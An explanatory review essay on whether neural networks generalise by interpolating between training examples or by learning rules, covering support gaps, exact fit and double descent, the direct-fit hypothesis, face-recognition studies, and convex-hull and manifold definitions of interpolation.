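# Can interpolation between training examples substitute for genuine generalisation in neural networks?

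## What counts as interpolation, and what is a gap in the data?

Interpolation means estimating an unknown value from known values on either side of it. A sailor who knows the tide heights at noon and one o'clock can interpolate to estimate the height at half past twelve. Neural networks make many of their predictions in a similar way. They tend to be accurate on cases that resemble their training examples and less reliable on cases that don't. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. One view is that with enough varied examples, almost every new case might lie between known ones, so a network could predict it without learning the rule that produced the examples. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein named this approach direct fit. The opposing view is that some cases will always fall outside the examples, and that a network can handle those only if it has learned the rule.

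### Networks, training and test sets

Taken literally, a neural network is an elaborate curve fitter, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and its output is another list, such as a probability for each person the photograph might show. The network computes its output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds further adjustable numbers, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The most common such function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes such networks as dividing the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions and applying a linear formula inside each.

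Training sets the network's weights. Engineers collect examples, each pairing an input with its correct output, or label, and choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The weights start at random values. An algorithm then works out whether increasing each weight slightly would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Gradient descent repeats this step many thousands of times. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

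A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, because a lookup table could achieve the same. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled examples as a test set and measure the network's errors on those. This method assumes that the training cases and all new cases are independent draws from a single, unknown probability distribution. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this a substantial assumption about the "uniformity of nature". Under it, every classifier has a true risk, the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw, and the error rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of that risk. Generalisation, in the ordinary technical sense, is good when the true risk is close to the error on the training examples.

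### Thin coverage and no coverage

The training distribution describes which cases can appear as training examples and how often. Its support is the set of cases it can produce. If a company trains a face recogniser on identity card photographs and one in a thousand shows a face in profile, profiles are in the support but the examples cover them thinly. This is a density gap. If the rules for identity cards forbid profiles, they are outside the support, which makes them a support gap. Either gap does harm only if the recogniser is later used on faces in profile.

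*Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017) reports a very similar experiment. When the training faces turned no more than 45 degrees to either side, recognition dropped sharply beyond that range. When the training set covered all angles but was heavily weighted towards frontal views, recognition of extreme angles again fell significantly. The same number of photographs, spread evenly over the angles, gave nearly perfect recognition throughout. *Pose-invariant face recognition via feature-space pose frontalization* (2025) still describes a noticeable difference in accuracy between frontal and profile faces and attributes it partly to unbalanced training sets. The difference also arises because a turned head hides some features and distorts others, which makes profiles harder to recognise even with balanced training sets.

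More data from the same source will shrink a density gap but not a support gap. For example, a company that collects ten times as many photographs gets about ten times as many profiles, but if the source contains no profiles, it still gets none. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this contrast for yes-or-no labels on an infinite list of possible cases. If every case has some chance of appearing in training, enough data will eventually reveal any disagreement between two candidate rules. If some cases have no chance, a learner can draw infinitely many different training cases and still never meet the ones that would tell two rules apart. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) similarly notes that the training distribution leaves the relation between input and label arbitrary outside the support, so nobody can estimate it from that distribution's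 data. A network still produces an output for such a case, which is determined by its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data equally well.

*Contextures* (2025) distinguishes *subpopulation shift*, where the cases met in use all lie within the training support but in different proportions from those in training, from *domain generalisation*, where cases may also lie outside that support. The paper describes prediction under a changed distribution as extremely hard in theory and in practice, and restricts its analysis to subpopulation shift.

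Test sets are poor at revealing either kind of gap, because engineers normally split them off from the same collection as the training set. A recogniser that fails on every profile and succeeds on every other face has a test accuracy of 99.9 per cent if one test photograph in a thousand is a profile, and 100 per cent if none are. Engineers also cannot always tell which kind of gap a missing case represents. A sample of ten thousand photographs would probably contain no profiles if they turned up once in a million, just as it would if the collection process made them impossible. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how the photographs were collected, which can be only partly inferred from the sample.

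### Lying between examples, and fitting them exactly

The word "interpolation" has two technical meanings, and arguments about neural networks often shift between them. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), a page of online notes about one of the meanings, includes an apology to readers looking for the other.

In the older sense of the word, a prediction interpolates when the new case lies among the training examples and extrapolates when it lies outside their range, although researchers disagree about what "among" should mean for inputs with hundreds of dimensions. The face-recognition experiment also tested interpolation in this sense. It used sparser training angles, leaving wide gaps between the frontal view and 45 degrees on either side. VGG-16, a deep image network, recognised every face across the whole range, while the older and shallower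 AlexNet did much worse at the angles in between. Both networks had the same training examples, so having examples on both sides of a new angle did not guarantee a right answer. The network's inductive bias also had to suit the way faces change as they turn.

In the other meaning, a network interpolates its training data when it reproduces every training label exactly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) use the word this way in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, as do most theorists who write about deep learning. Calling this *exact fit* avoids confusion. Exact fit and prediction from surrounding examples are independent. A straight line drawn through a scatter of points may touch none of them and still give good estimates in between. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the label of the closest training example, fits its data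 exactly and returns an answer for any input, even one far from every example. From here on, "interpolation" means prediction from surrounding examples.

### Why exact fit surprised statisticians

For decades, textbooks treated an exact fit to the training data as a sign of overfitting. Real labels contain noise, and a function flexible enough to match every noisy label should vary erratically between the training points. Theory gave this intuition some support, since it guarantees that training error is close to true risk when the learner chooses from a set of functions with limited capacity, which roughly means a limited ability to fit arbitrary labels. Many practitioners assumed that trained networks generalised because something kept their capacity low in practice.

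Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that assumption by removing any relation between images and labels. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random one. An Inception network, an image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters, still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set. It scored 9.78 per cent on the test set, about what random guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly and scored about 86 per cent on the test set, even without any of the usual methods for limiting complexity. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes, a network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. Limited capacity therefore could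 not explain the success on real labels, since the same network had enough capacity to memorise random ones.

Belkin and colleagues then traced how test error changes as a model grows. Error first falls and then rises, as textbooks describe, until the model is just large enough to fit the training set. Past that size, error falls again, often below its earlier minimum. They named this curve *double descent*. In one experiment, they trained a simple two-layer network, whose first layer stayed fixed at random values, on 10,000 handwritten digits. Error peaked at 10,000 adjustable features, one per example, where the network was useless as a classifier. In their explanation, a model with barely enough parameters can fit every point only with a rough function, whereas a larger model has many exact fits, some of them smooth, and the learning procedure favours the smooth ones. They illustrated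 this by fitting a curve through ten points. The overall size of the coefficients, which they used to measure roughness, was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000.

*Benign overfitting* is an exact fit to noisy labels that does almost no damage to prediction. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when it occurs in the simplest case, a linear model with more parameters than examples, where the learner picks the smallest coefficients that fit exactly. Let n be the number of examples, k the number of directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and R the effective number of remaining directions, in which they vary little. Up to constant factors, the noise adds k/n + n/R to the prediction error. Both terms are small when k is far below n and R is far above n, because the model then spreads the noise thinly over a great many directions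 that hardly affect its predictions. These conditions are demanding, and an exact fit often does more harm. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign cases from *tempered* ones, where the noise clearly hurts prediction but the learned function remains roughly right, and *catastrophic* ones, like those at the peak of double descent.

Researchers are still debating whether all this has a satisfactory explanation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of it is special to neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150, with larger penalties on higher powers, can also fit pure noise perfectly and yet follow a simple trend when the data have one. Wilson relies on long-established theorems that bound the expected error on new data by the training error plus a term that grows with the length of the learned function's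 description. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that "simple" has no fixed meaning for a single function, because a change of coding scheme can make a short description long. The bounds hold for any code chosen in advance, but they are informative only when the code happens to suit the problem, and the theorems do not explain why it should.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, mostly work under different conditions, because their training text exceeds what they could store. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-type models. Once the data exceeded a model's total capacity, the model shifted from storing particular passages to learning reusable patterns. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that the difference between training and test loss is extremely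 small when such models pass over their data only a few times. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes whether benign overfitting occurs in language modelling as an open question.

None of these findings alone shows how a network performs in gaps in its training data. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a republished version of the random-label work, defines generalisation as performance on new data "from the very same process" as the training data. Belkin's and Bartlett's teams also measure error on new draws from the training distribution, and Wilson's bounds apply to the same kind of error. A face recogniser trained on front-facing identity photographs could fit them exactly, do well on new photographs of the same kind, and still fail on all profiles.

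Later work has examined how an exact fit performs when the inputs change. In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) found that for linear models fitted exactly to real images, blurring the test images lowered the error and adding visual noise raised it. Consistent with this, *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) shows that the fit can stay benign if the new inputs vary no more than the old ones, in order of magnitude, along the unimportant directions. Both analyses assume that a linear rule also governs the new inputs, which the data cannot confirm in a support gap.

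### What "genuine" generalisation could mean

If accuracy on fresh draws is too weak a standard, something has to replace it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, offers a scale with three levels:

- *Local generalisation* is the handling of new points from a known distribution after dense sampling, as when a classifier tells unfamiliar cats from unfamiliar dogs.
- *Broad generalisation* covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a domestic robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make coffee.
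- *Extreme generalisation* extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet knew of no example outside biology.

Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to its developer. If an engineer anticipates profiles and writes a rule for them, the recogniser can handle them even though its training set contained none, but only because the engineer anticipated them.

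The scale classifies situations by how new they are, and it is hard to draw sharp boundaries on it. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 observes that language models answer correctly when a user misspells a question or phrases it in a completely novel way, which already goes beyond new samples from the same distribution. shash42 proposes treating generalisation as a matter of distance from what the model has met in training. However, distance alone does not show how a model reached a right answer. In Freeborn's history of astronomy, Tycho Brahe could predict the position of Mars by interpolating in his accurate records of where it had been, while Johannes Kepler could derive the position from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.

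From here on, *genuine generalisation* means answering correctly in cases where the answer can't be inferred from nearby training examples alone, usually because the learner has acquired a rule or mechanism. Like distance from the training examples, it comes in degrees. A face recogniser trained on thousands of profiles can identify another profile without generalising in this sense, but one trained on no profiles would need something like knowledge of how a head looks from the side. Close to the dates of Brahe's observations, interpolation and Kepler's method give almost the same position for Mars, so a correct prediction there is no evidence that the learner has discovered that the orbit is an ellipse.

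## Why might dense data make extrapolation unnecessary?

*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020), a neuroscience paper, makes the fullest case for relying on interpolation. It proposes that brains and artificial networks both succeed by fitting a huge number of adjustable connections to a huge amount of experience, usually without finding the underlying rules. It argues against an older view in linguistics and psychology that experience is far too limited for this to work.

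### The case that learners need rules

From the 1960s onwards, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech, and receive too little correction, to work out a grammar from examples alone. Yet they produce and understand sentences unlike any they have heard. Chomsky concluded that much of the necessary knowledge must be inborn, an argument linguists call the poverty of the stimulus. Many psychologists extended it to the rest of the mind. They reasoned that a brain has to handle an almost unlimited range of situations after seeing only a few examples, and that it could do so only by using rules, inborn or learned.

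Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, made a related claim about neural networks testable. Suppose every input is a list of features, each either on or off. The *training space* contains every input whose individual feature values all appeared in training, even if they never appeared together. An input with even one new value lies outside it. Marcus informally equates predictions inside the training space with interpolation and predictions outside it with extrapolation.

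Marcus trained a small network to copy strings of ten binary digits. When training included all 1,024 possible strings, the network learned the task easily. Marcus then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. Given ten ones, it returned nine ones and a zero. Changing the number of layers, the number of units or the order of the examples made no difference. Adults shown a shorter version of the puzzle consistently copied the final 1.

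Marcus acknowledged that the network's answer was consistent with its training examples, in which the last digit of the output had never been 1. The training algorithm explains why the network did not answer as people do. Each change to a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit it leads from, so the weights from an input that is always zero never change. The weights leading into one output also change independently of the errors at other outputs, so learning to copy nine digits does not help the network copy the tenth. More examples of the same kind would not help. According to Marcus, a network that had learned to complete "a rose is a rose" with 999 different words would still fail on the thousandth. Experience with the missing digit in a different task did not help either. A network that had learned to copy all ten digits, and then to reverse strings using only even numbers,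 could not reverse odd ones.

Elman, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, replied the same year that animals have the same limitation. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes fail to develop neurons that respond to them. Elman was more interested in familiar words in unfamiliar positions. By the age of three a child has heard perhaps 10 to 30 million words, but surely not every word in every grammatical role. Elman trained a network to predict the next word on 1,000 sentences from a small artificial language, in which "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. After 10,000 training steps the network nevertheless predicted "boy" as a possible object of "talk to". "Boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", so the network represented all four similarly and applied what it had learned about the others to "boy".

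Elman's result means that a combination missing from the data does not always require extrapolation, since the network may represent it as lying among familiar ones. But if a word is very common and still never appears in some position, the network is less likely to predict it there. That is often sensible, because English speakers say "she melted the ice" but never "she disappeared the ice".

### Sampling the whole range

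Hasson and colleagues agree that networks fail outside the range of their training examples. They think psychologists have overestimated how much this matters, because laboratory experiments vary only a few things over a narrow range, which gives rules a clear advantage. If data follow a parabola, someone who finds the formula from a short stretch can predict the rest of the curve, while a flexible model fitted to the same stretch cannot. But this works only if the formula holds beyond that stretch, and it often won't in a world where many factors interact.

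Their alternative is to sample so widely and densely that almost every future case falls among past ones. They call the region the examples cover the *interpolation zone*. Inside it, a model can predict well by local methods, such as averaging similar cases, without describing the data as a whole. They also argue that brains have the capacity and the data for this. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 300 million adjustable connections. In a year, a person may see thousands of examples of an everyday category, each from thousands of angles, and a child hears several million words.

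In one of three simulations illustrating the argument, Hasson and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 points from a sine curve, with inputs between −5 and 5. The network had three hidden layers of 300 units and about 180,600 weights. They then tested it on 10,000 new points between −15 and 15. It predicted as well as the sine formula inside the training range, but its predictions outside that range bore little relation to the curve. Hasson and colleagues argue that even where the network was accurate, it had learned to interpolate between examples rather than learning the sine function, and that any resemblance to a sine came from the training data.

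Another simulation used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. It learned from waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, excluding exactly 3 and 4. It had to predict the next 100 values of a wave from 100 values covering one second. It succeeded at 3 and 4 cycles per second and failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6. Predicting the waves at 3 and 4 was a mild test, since the training data included close frequencies on either side of each.

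The last simulation used a curve that followed the sine between −5 and 5 and wandered at random beyond it. The network from the first simulation was retrained on 30,000 points spread from −15 to 15, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new points over the whole range. The sine formula would have been useless outside the middle section. Nothing in that section indicates what the curve does at 10, so no learner could have predicted it without samples from that part of the curve.

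These demonstrations illustrate the idea, but they are much simpler than the problems brains face. They used one input and about a thousand examples per unit of distance, so every test point had training points very close to it. Averaging the nearest few would have worked about as well as a network. Covering the possible combinations of thousands of inputs is far harder.

### What happens with faces

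The direct-fit account's main example with realistic inputs is FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015 that reduces a photograph from 145,200 numbers to 128. During training, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that photographs of the same person end up close together and photographs of different people end up further apart. After training on 200 million photographs of 8 million people, FaceNet could recognise people who were not in the training set, and scored between 95 and 99 per cent on common benchmarks. On the direct-fit account, a stranger's face is a new point surrounded by known ones.

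Hasson and colleagues predicted that the same network, if trained only on Western faces, would show an *other-race effect*, the psychological term for people's tendency to recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others. They also predicted that training it on the faces of about 5,000 people, roughly as many as a person knows, would bring its performance down to a human level.

In *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Reveals the Mechanism*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that bears directly on the other-race prediction. They trained one copy of a face-recognition network on 304 white people, another on 304 Asian people, and a third on 152 of each. They then retrained the final layer of each copy on a new set of people from both groups and tested it on other photographs of them. The first copy was better at identifying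 white faces and the second was better at Asian faces, while the third showed no significant difference. The differences in the first two copies were moderate, at about 0.56 and 0.38 standard deviations, so features learned from one group still worked fairly well for the other.

Differences in coverage did not always produce differences in accuracy. The original version of the network was trained on about four times as many black people as Asian people, yet Tian and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between those groups. The network did represent white faces, the large majority of its training data, as more spread out, which makes individuals easier to tell apart. In *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of East Asian and white volunteers, and found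 evidence that human brains also pack other-race faces more closely together.

Systems that are highly accurate on ordinary photographs can also make strange errors. *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways* (Hancock, Somai and Mileva, 2020) tested six commercial systems that outperformed typical people on standard face-matching tests. The same systems accepted pairs that people would have rejected, in which the researchers had altered one face to look like a different sex or race. The systems that did best on the standard tests accepted the most of these pairs. Such alterations are presumably rare in training data, and the standard tests did not reveal the problem.

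### Five conditions and a concession

Flexibility alone does not make direct fit work, since a flexible network can also memorise random labels, as Zhang and colleagues showed. Hasson and colleagues infer that success depends on the world as well as on the model, and they set five conditions:

1. **The world has a stable structure.** Faces change slowly enough for old photographs to help with new ones. If people occasionally swapped noses, recognition would become much harder.
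2. **The examples cover that structure densely and widely.** For faces, that includes different viewpoints, different lighting and objects that hide part of the face.
3. **The model can represent many dimensions at once.** It needs millions of adjustable parameters to capture how features vary together.
4. **Training has a suitable objective.** The same photographs could teach a network to sort faces by identity or by the length of their eyelashes, and the latter is rarely useful.
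5. **Something restrains the fit.** Regularisation, meaning any pressure towards smoother or simpler functions, stops a flexible model from varying wildly between examples.

There is direct evidence that the training objective matters. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found an other-race effect in networks trained to recognise individual faces. It did not appear in networks trained to classify objects, even when they also learned to detect faces and saw just as many, so exposure to faces was not enough to produce the effect.

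The argument depends mostly on the world having a stable structure and the training data covering it widely. Hasson and colleagues write that a drastic change from the familiar world would probably cause catastrophic failure, but they hope that, "the impending climate collapse notwithstanding", people will rarely meet one.

They also limit the claim mainly to what psychologists call System 1, the fast, automatic thinking behind skills such as recognising faces and following speech. System 2 is slow and deliberate. They accept that people at their best look for general rules, and that extrapolating to qualitatively new situations requires this kind of understanding. In 2020, direct-fit models seemed to them unable to develop mathematics and logic. However, they left open how much System 2 really adds, since networks were already learning to translate languages and do calculus. They think deliberate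 reasoning must somehow emerge from interpolation.

### How other researchers have responded

The citation database Scopus lists 282 works that cite Hasson and colleagues' paper. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) adopted the direct-fit idea and tested it on a case that seems hard for any theory based on rich experience. Newborn chicks raised with a single object can soon recognise objects by shape, which suggests inborn knowledge. The researchers built a virtual version of the chicks' chamber and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of an agent moving through it. They used these images to train a vision transformer, a general-purpose network with no built-in knowledge of objects, to represent images recorded close together in time as similar.

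The network grouped objects by colour before training, but afterwards it grouped them by shape, including objects it had never seen. The variety of views was crucial. Networks mostly failed to develop robust shape perception when the agent could not turn its head, or when it jumped between places without seeing the views in between. At one network size, nine out of ten copies learned to group by shape with free exploration, compared with four out of ten when the views never showed the object getting nearer or further away. This supports the emphasis on dense and varied sampling, and shows that a world with only one object can still provide plenty of data.

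Other results from the same study make inborn structure look more important. Convolutional networks, whose design builds in assumptions about the layout of images, learned shape in nearly all the restricted conditions, so prior structure had made up for missing experience. The transformers also had help, because their training included artificially altered copies of the images. When Pandey and colleagues trained transformers on video from cameras worn by people, without any altered copies, the networks kept grouping by colour. Adding copies in grey or with shifted colours solved the problem, presumably by making colour a poor guide to what belonged together. A simulated retina with colour vision only near its centre also worked. So what looked like learning from experience alone also depended on how the images were processed before the network learned from them.

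*Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) reaches a different conclusion about brains from the direct-fit paper, which it does not discuss. Mitra analyses a version of the nearest-neighbour method that fits every training label exactly and, with unlimited data, predicts as accurately as any method could. Its output stays constant beyond the range of its examples. Mitra argues that if deep networks succeed in a similar way, they are poor models of animals, which often learn from far fewer examples. People reach a similar level to a network at video games after far less play, and some animal instincts require little or no training. Mitra attributes the difference to circuits that genes lay down in advance.

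Hasson and colleagues also say that the genome may strongly constrain what a brain learns, so their position is closer to Mitra's than it first appears. They disagree about how much detailed knowledge has to be there at the start. The amount of training data is evidence for Mitra's view. GPT-2, the language model in the direct-fit paper, learned from 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly seven billion words. Elman's figures suggest that this is hundreds of times what a three-year-old has heard. *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* suggests that when a model needs far more data than a person gets, learned rules may be the better explanation of what people do, since a rule compresses many examples. It adds that the brain may still rely on strong associations for other tasks.

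A more basic objection is that networks may not interpolate at all. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, using a strict geometric definition of interpolation. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) rejects that definition as a guide to what networks do.

### Removing a gap and crossing one

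Widening the data changes which cases count as new. The network trained on the sine curve between −5 and 5 was wrong at 10. Hasson and colleagues got good predictions there by training a new network with examples from around 10, which they could do because they already had the answers. The new network therefore didn't have to extrapolate to 10. Similarly, in Marcus's copying experiment, training on all 1,024 strings removed the difficulty with odd numbers, but it also left no new strings on which to test whether the network had understood copying. Judging by the string-reversal result, coverage may have to be built up again for each new task.

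Hasson and colleagues write that a broad interpolation zone "effectively mimics extrapolation", and that a model's inability to extrapolate matters less as the zone grows. More varied data might also lead a network to learn the underlying rule, which would be genuine generalisation.

For many purposes, the difference between interpolation and genuine generalisation is unimportant. If a face recogniser fails on profiles, its makers can add side-on photographs to the training data, and users have no reason to care whether the system understands the geometry of heads. A noughts-and-crosses board has only 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements, including some that can't occur in play, so a program could store a good move for every position. Covering the cases with data works well when the relevant ones can be listed or sampled in advance, somebody can supply the right answers, and those answers stay the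 same.

Training data can't always cover future cases densely. Mitra points to the widespread faults in AI systems when the Covid pandemic suddenly changed the conditions they worked in. Engineers can collect new data after such a change, and Mitra thinks continual retraining may succeed in narrow applications. But retraining can't prevent the errors made before the new data arrive.

Rare disasters are hard to cover with data even when the underlying conditions never change. A flood with a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year has about a two-in-three chance of being absent from forty years of local records. More data would close this gap, but it can only be collected as floods happen, and the first severe flood may matter most.

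High average accuracy is little protection against an adversary who needs to find only one image that the system gets wrong. Mitra's nearest-neighbour method shows how such errors can remain in a region well covered by training data. The method reproduces every training label, so a mislabelled example creates a small area of error around itself. Random tests will almost never hit these areas, but a deliberate search can find them. Adding each discovered attack to the training set removes that attack, but the adversary can then look for another.

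In science, researchers are often trying to find out the right answers for new cases. *Calibration of ionic and cellular cardiac electrophysiology models*, which covers simulating the electrical behaviour of heart cells, gives the example of animal experiments that aim to learn about people. The paper accepts that curve fitting may be enough when a model's use closely resembles the conditions behind its data. In its illustration of the opposite case, the curve that fits the data best gives the worst predictions over the full range, while a model based on physical mechanisms extrapolates reliably. This depends on the model representing those mechanisms accurately enough. A wrong mechanism can be as misleading outside the data as a flexible curve, so scientists still need some independent reason to trust the rule they have found.

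## Can enough data surround every new case?

The argument for direct fit holds only if new cases fall among the training examples. Whether they do depends on the definition of "among", and researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the same kinds of network and the same photographs. Even if researchers agreed on a definition, covering every case may take more data than anyone could collect.

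### The convex hull

Balestriero and colleagues count a prediction as interpolation only if the new case lies in the convex hull of the training examples. The hull contains every weighted average of the examples whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. For photographs of equal size, the hull contains every image you can make by blending the training photographs in different proportions. Most of these blends are blurry, so a sharp new photograph is rarely one of them.

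A point lies outside the hull if it goes further in some direction than every training example. With one input there are only two directions to check, up and down, but with hundreds of inputs there are vastly more. A new case lies inside the hull only if, in each direction, at least one training example goes as far or further.

Balestriero and colleagues seriously underestimate how many points are needed to surround a new one. They support their argument with a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, which they take to mean that a new point will almost certainly fall inside the sample's hull if the sample is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if it is smaller. At d = 100 this threshold is about 11 trillion points. But the theorem, which Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988, gives the sample size needed for even one of the points to lie inside the hull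 of the others. Filling the ball takes far more points, roughly d^(d/2), or 10¹⁰⁰ at d = 100. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020) give this threshold in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* and credit it to Pivovarov. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018) derive the same threshold from a more general theorem in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*.

The number is so large because most new points lie very close to the surface of the ball. In 100 dimensions, 63 per cent of the volume is within 1 per cent of the radius from the surface. A slice through one of these points, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off a small cap. If no training example falls in the cap, the new point is further out in that direction than all of them and must be outside the hull. A bound that Bonnet and colleagues prove puts the chance of a random example landing in the cap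 at less than one in 10⁸⁷.

Other shapes take fewer examples to fill. If each input varies independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is about 2.14^d, or 10³³ at d = 100. For inputs that follow independent bell curves, it is about e^(d/2), or 5 × 10²¹ at d = 100. These formulas describe how the requirement grows with d, so they give only rough figures for any particular d. All these thresholds are far larger than any real dataset, so interpolation in the hull sense remains infeasible despite the mistake about the ball.

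Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. An ImageNet photograph contains 150,528 numbers, which ResNet-18, a widely used image network, condenses to 512 features. They selected some of these features at random and checked how many of 100,000 test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. The share was 90 per cent with 10 features, 26 per cent with 20 and 1 per cent with 30.

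They repeated the test with an untrained ResNet-18, whose weights were random. The shares were almost the same, at 91, 30 and 3 per cent. Training makes the network's features far more useful for recognising objects, but it did not bring new ImageNet photographs inside the hull, so hull membership does not measure what makes the features useful. Balestriero and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. Their main point is that this definition of interpolation reveals little about how well a network will perform, not that networks are good at extrapolating, as their title suggests. They call for a better definition.

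### Closeness on a curved surface

The hull test is strict even for very simple data. Suppose someone records the position of the tip of a clock's minute hand once a minute. The time alone determines the position, so the intrinsic dimension of the data is one. Half a minute after a recording, the tip is between two recorded positions on the circle but outside the hull of the recorded positions, because straight lines between points on a circle run through the inside. Recording every second would still leave the positions between recordings outside the hull.

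Balestriero and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. Although their data lay on a one-dimensional path, the sample needed to surround new points grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the path wound through. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional space, adding further dimensions around it made no difference. Hull membership therefore depends on the smallest flat space that contains the data, which can have many more dimensions than the data themselves.

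Bonnasse-Gahot replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that the hull should be measured after flattening out such curves. The experiments used two kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each network represented an image with 128 numbers just before classifying it. To find out how many independent quantities lay behind those numbers, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress its input to a few numbers and then reconstruct the original from them. The first network then classified the test images using the reconstruction in place of the 128 numbers. If accuracy held up, the few numbers had kept the information needed for classification.

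Four to eight numbers were enough, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. Bonnasse-Gahot checked the method on artificial data of known intrinsic dimension and recovered the correct values. When the autoencoder compressed images to eight numbers or fewer, almost all the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. At 16 numbers about half did, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare images inside and outside the hull.

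The comparison showed that whether an image lay inside the hull mattered less than its distance to the nearest training image. Images outside the hull but close to a training image were likely to be classified correctly, and images inside it but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified. Across networks and datasets, hull membership did not reliably predict correct classification once distance was taken into account. Distance predicted it fairly consistently, although some ways of measuring distance failed for the weakest networks.

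The two studies are compatible, since whether a point is inside a hull depends on the coordinates used to describe it. The minute hand at half past is between two recordings when its position is measured along the circle, but outside them when it is measured by height and width. Freeborn concludes that both accounts are probably right, and that most predictions lie outside the convex hull but close to interpolation on the curved surface, or manifold, where the data lie. He adds that networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond that surface.

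Closeness is a more useful measure than hull membership, but it has limits as an explanation of a network's errors. Bonnasse-Gahot measured distances within representations that the networks had already learned. Training pushes images of the same class together, so an image that lands far from every cluster is one the network has failed to group with any class. Attributing the error to distance leaves unexplained how the network came to put some images close together and others far apart. An unusual input can also land close to familiar ones if the network ignores what makes it unusual. The experiments couldn't measure how often this happens, because all their test images came from the same collections as the training images.

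### Directions the data never take

Sometimes training examples do not vary at all in the direction that matters. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls prediction in this situation *hyperpolation* and defines it using the affine hull. Like the convex hull, the affine hull consists of weighted sums with weights that add up to one, but the weights can be negative. For two points it is the whole infinite line through them, and for three it is usually a plane. Ord calls a prediction interpolation inside the convex hull, extrapolation outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, and hyperpolation outside both.

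Hyperpolation might seem impossible, since no example shows what happens in the new direction. Ord's main counterexample starts with measurements along a line that follow the curve

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

Infinitely many surfaces contain this curve. The simplest way to extend it would be to assume that nothing changes away from the line. But 400 is 20², and replacing it with y² gives

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²)).

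This is a pattern of circular ripples, and the original curve is a slice through it 20 units from the centre. The full pattern has a simpler formula than the slice, because its height depends only on the distance from the centre, without the unexplained 400. Ord conjectures that it is the best extension of the curve. Even if that is right, the measurements can't show on which side of the line the centre lies.

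The inference works because the line crosses the ripples at many distances from their centre, so the slice contains evidence about the whole surface. It also relies on a preference for simple formulas. If the true surface were more complicated than the slice, the data would not distinguish it from all the other surfaces that fit. Ord cites a 2012 psychology experiment in which people successfully made such inferences.

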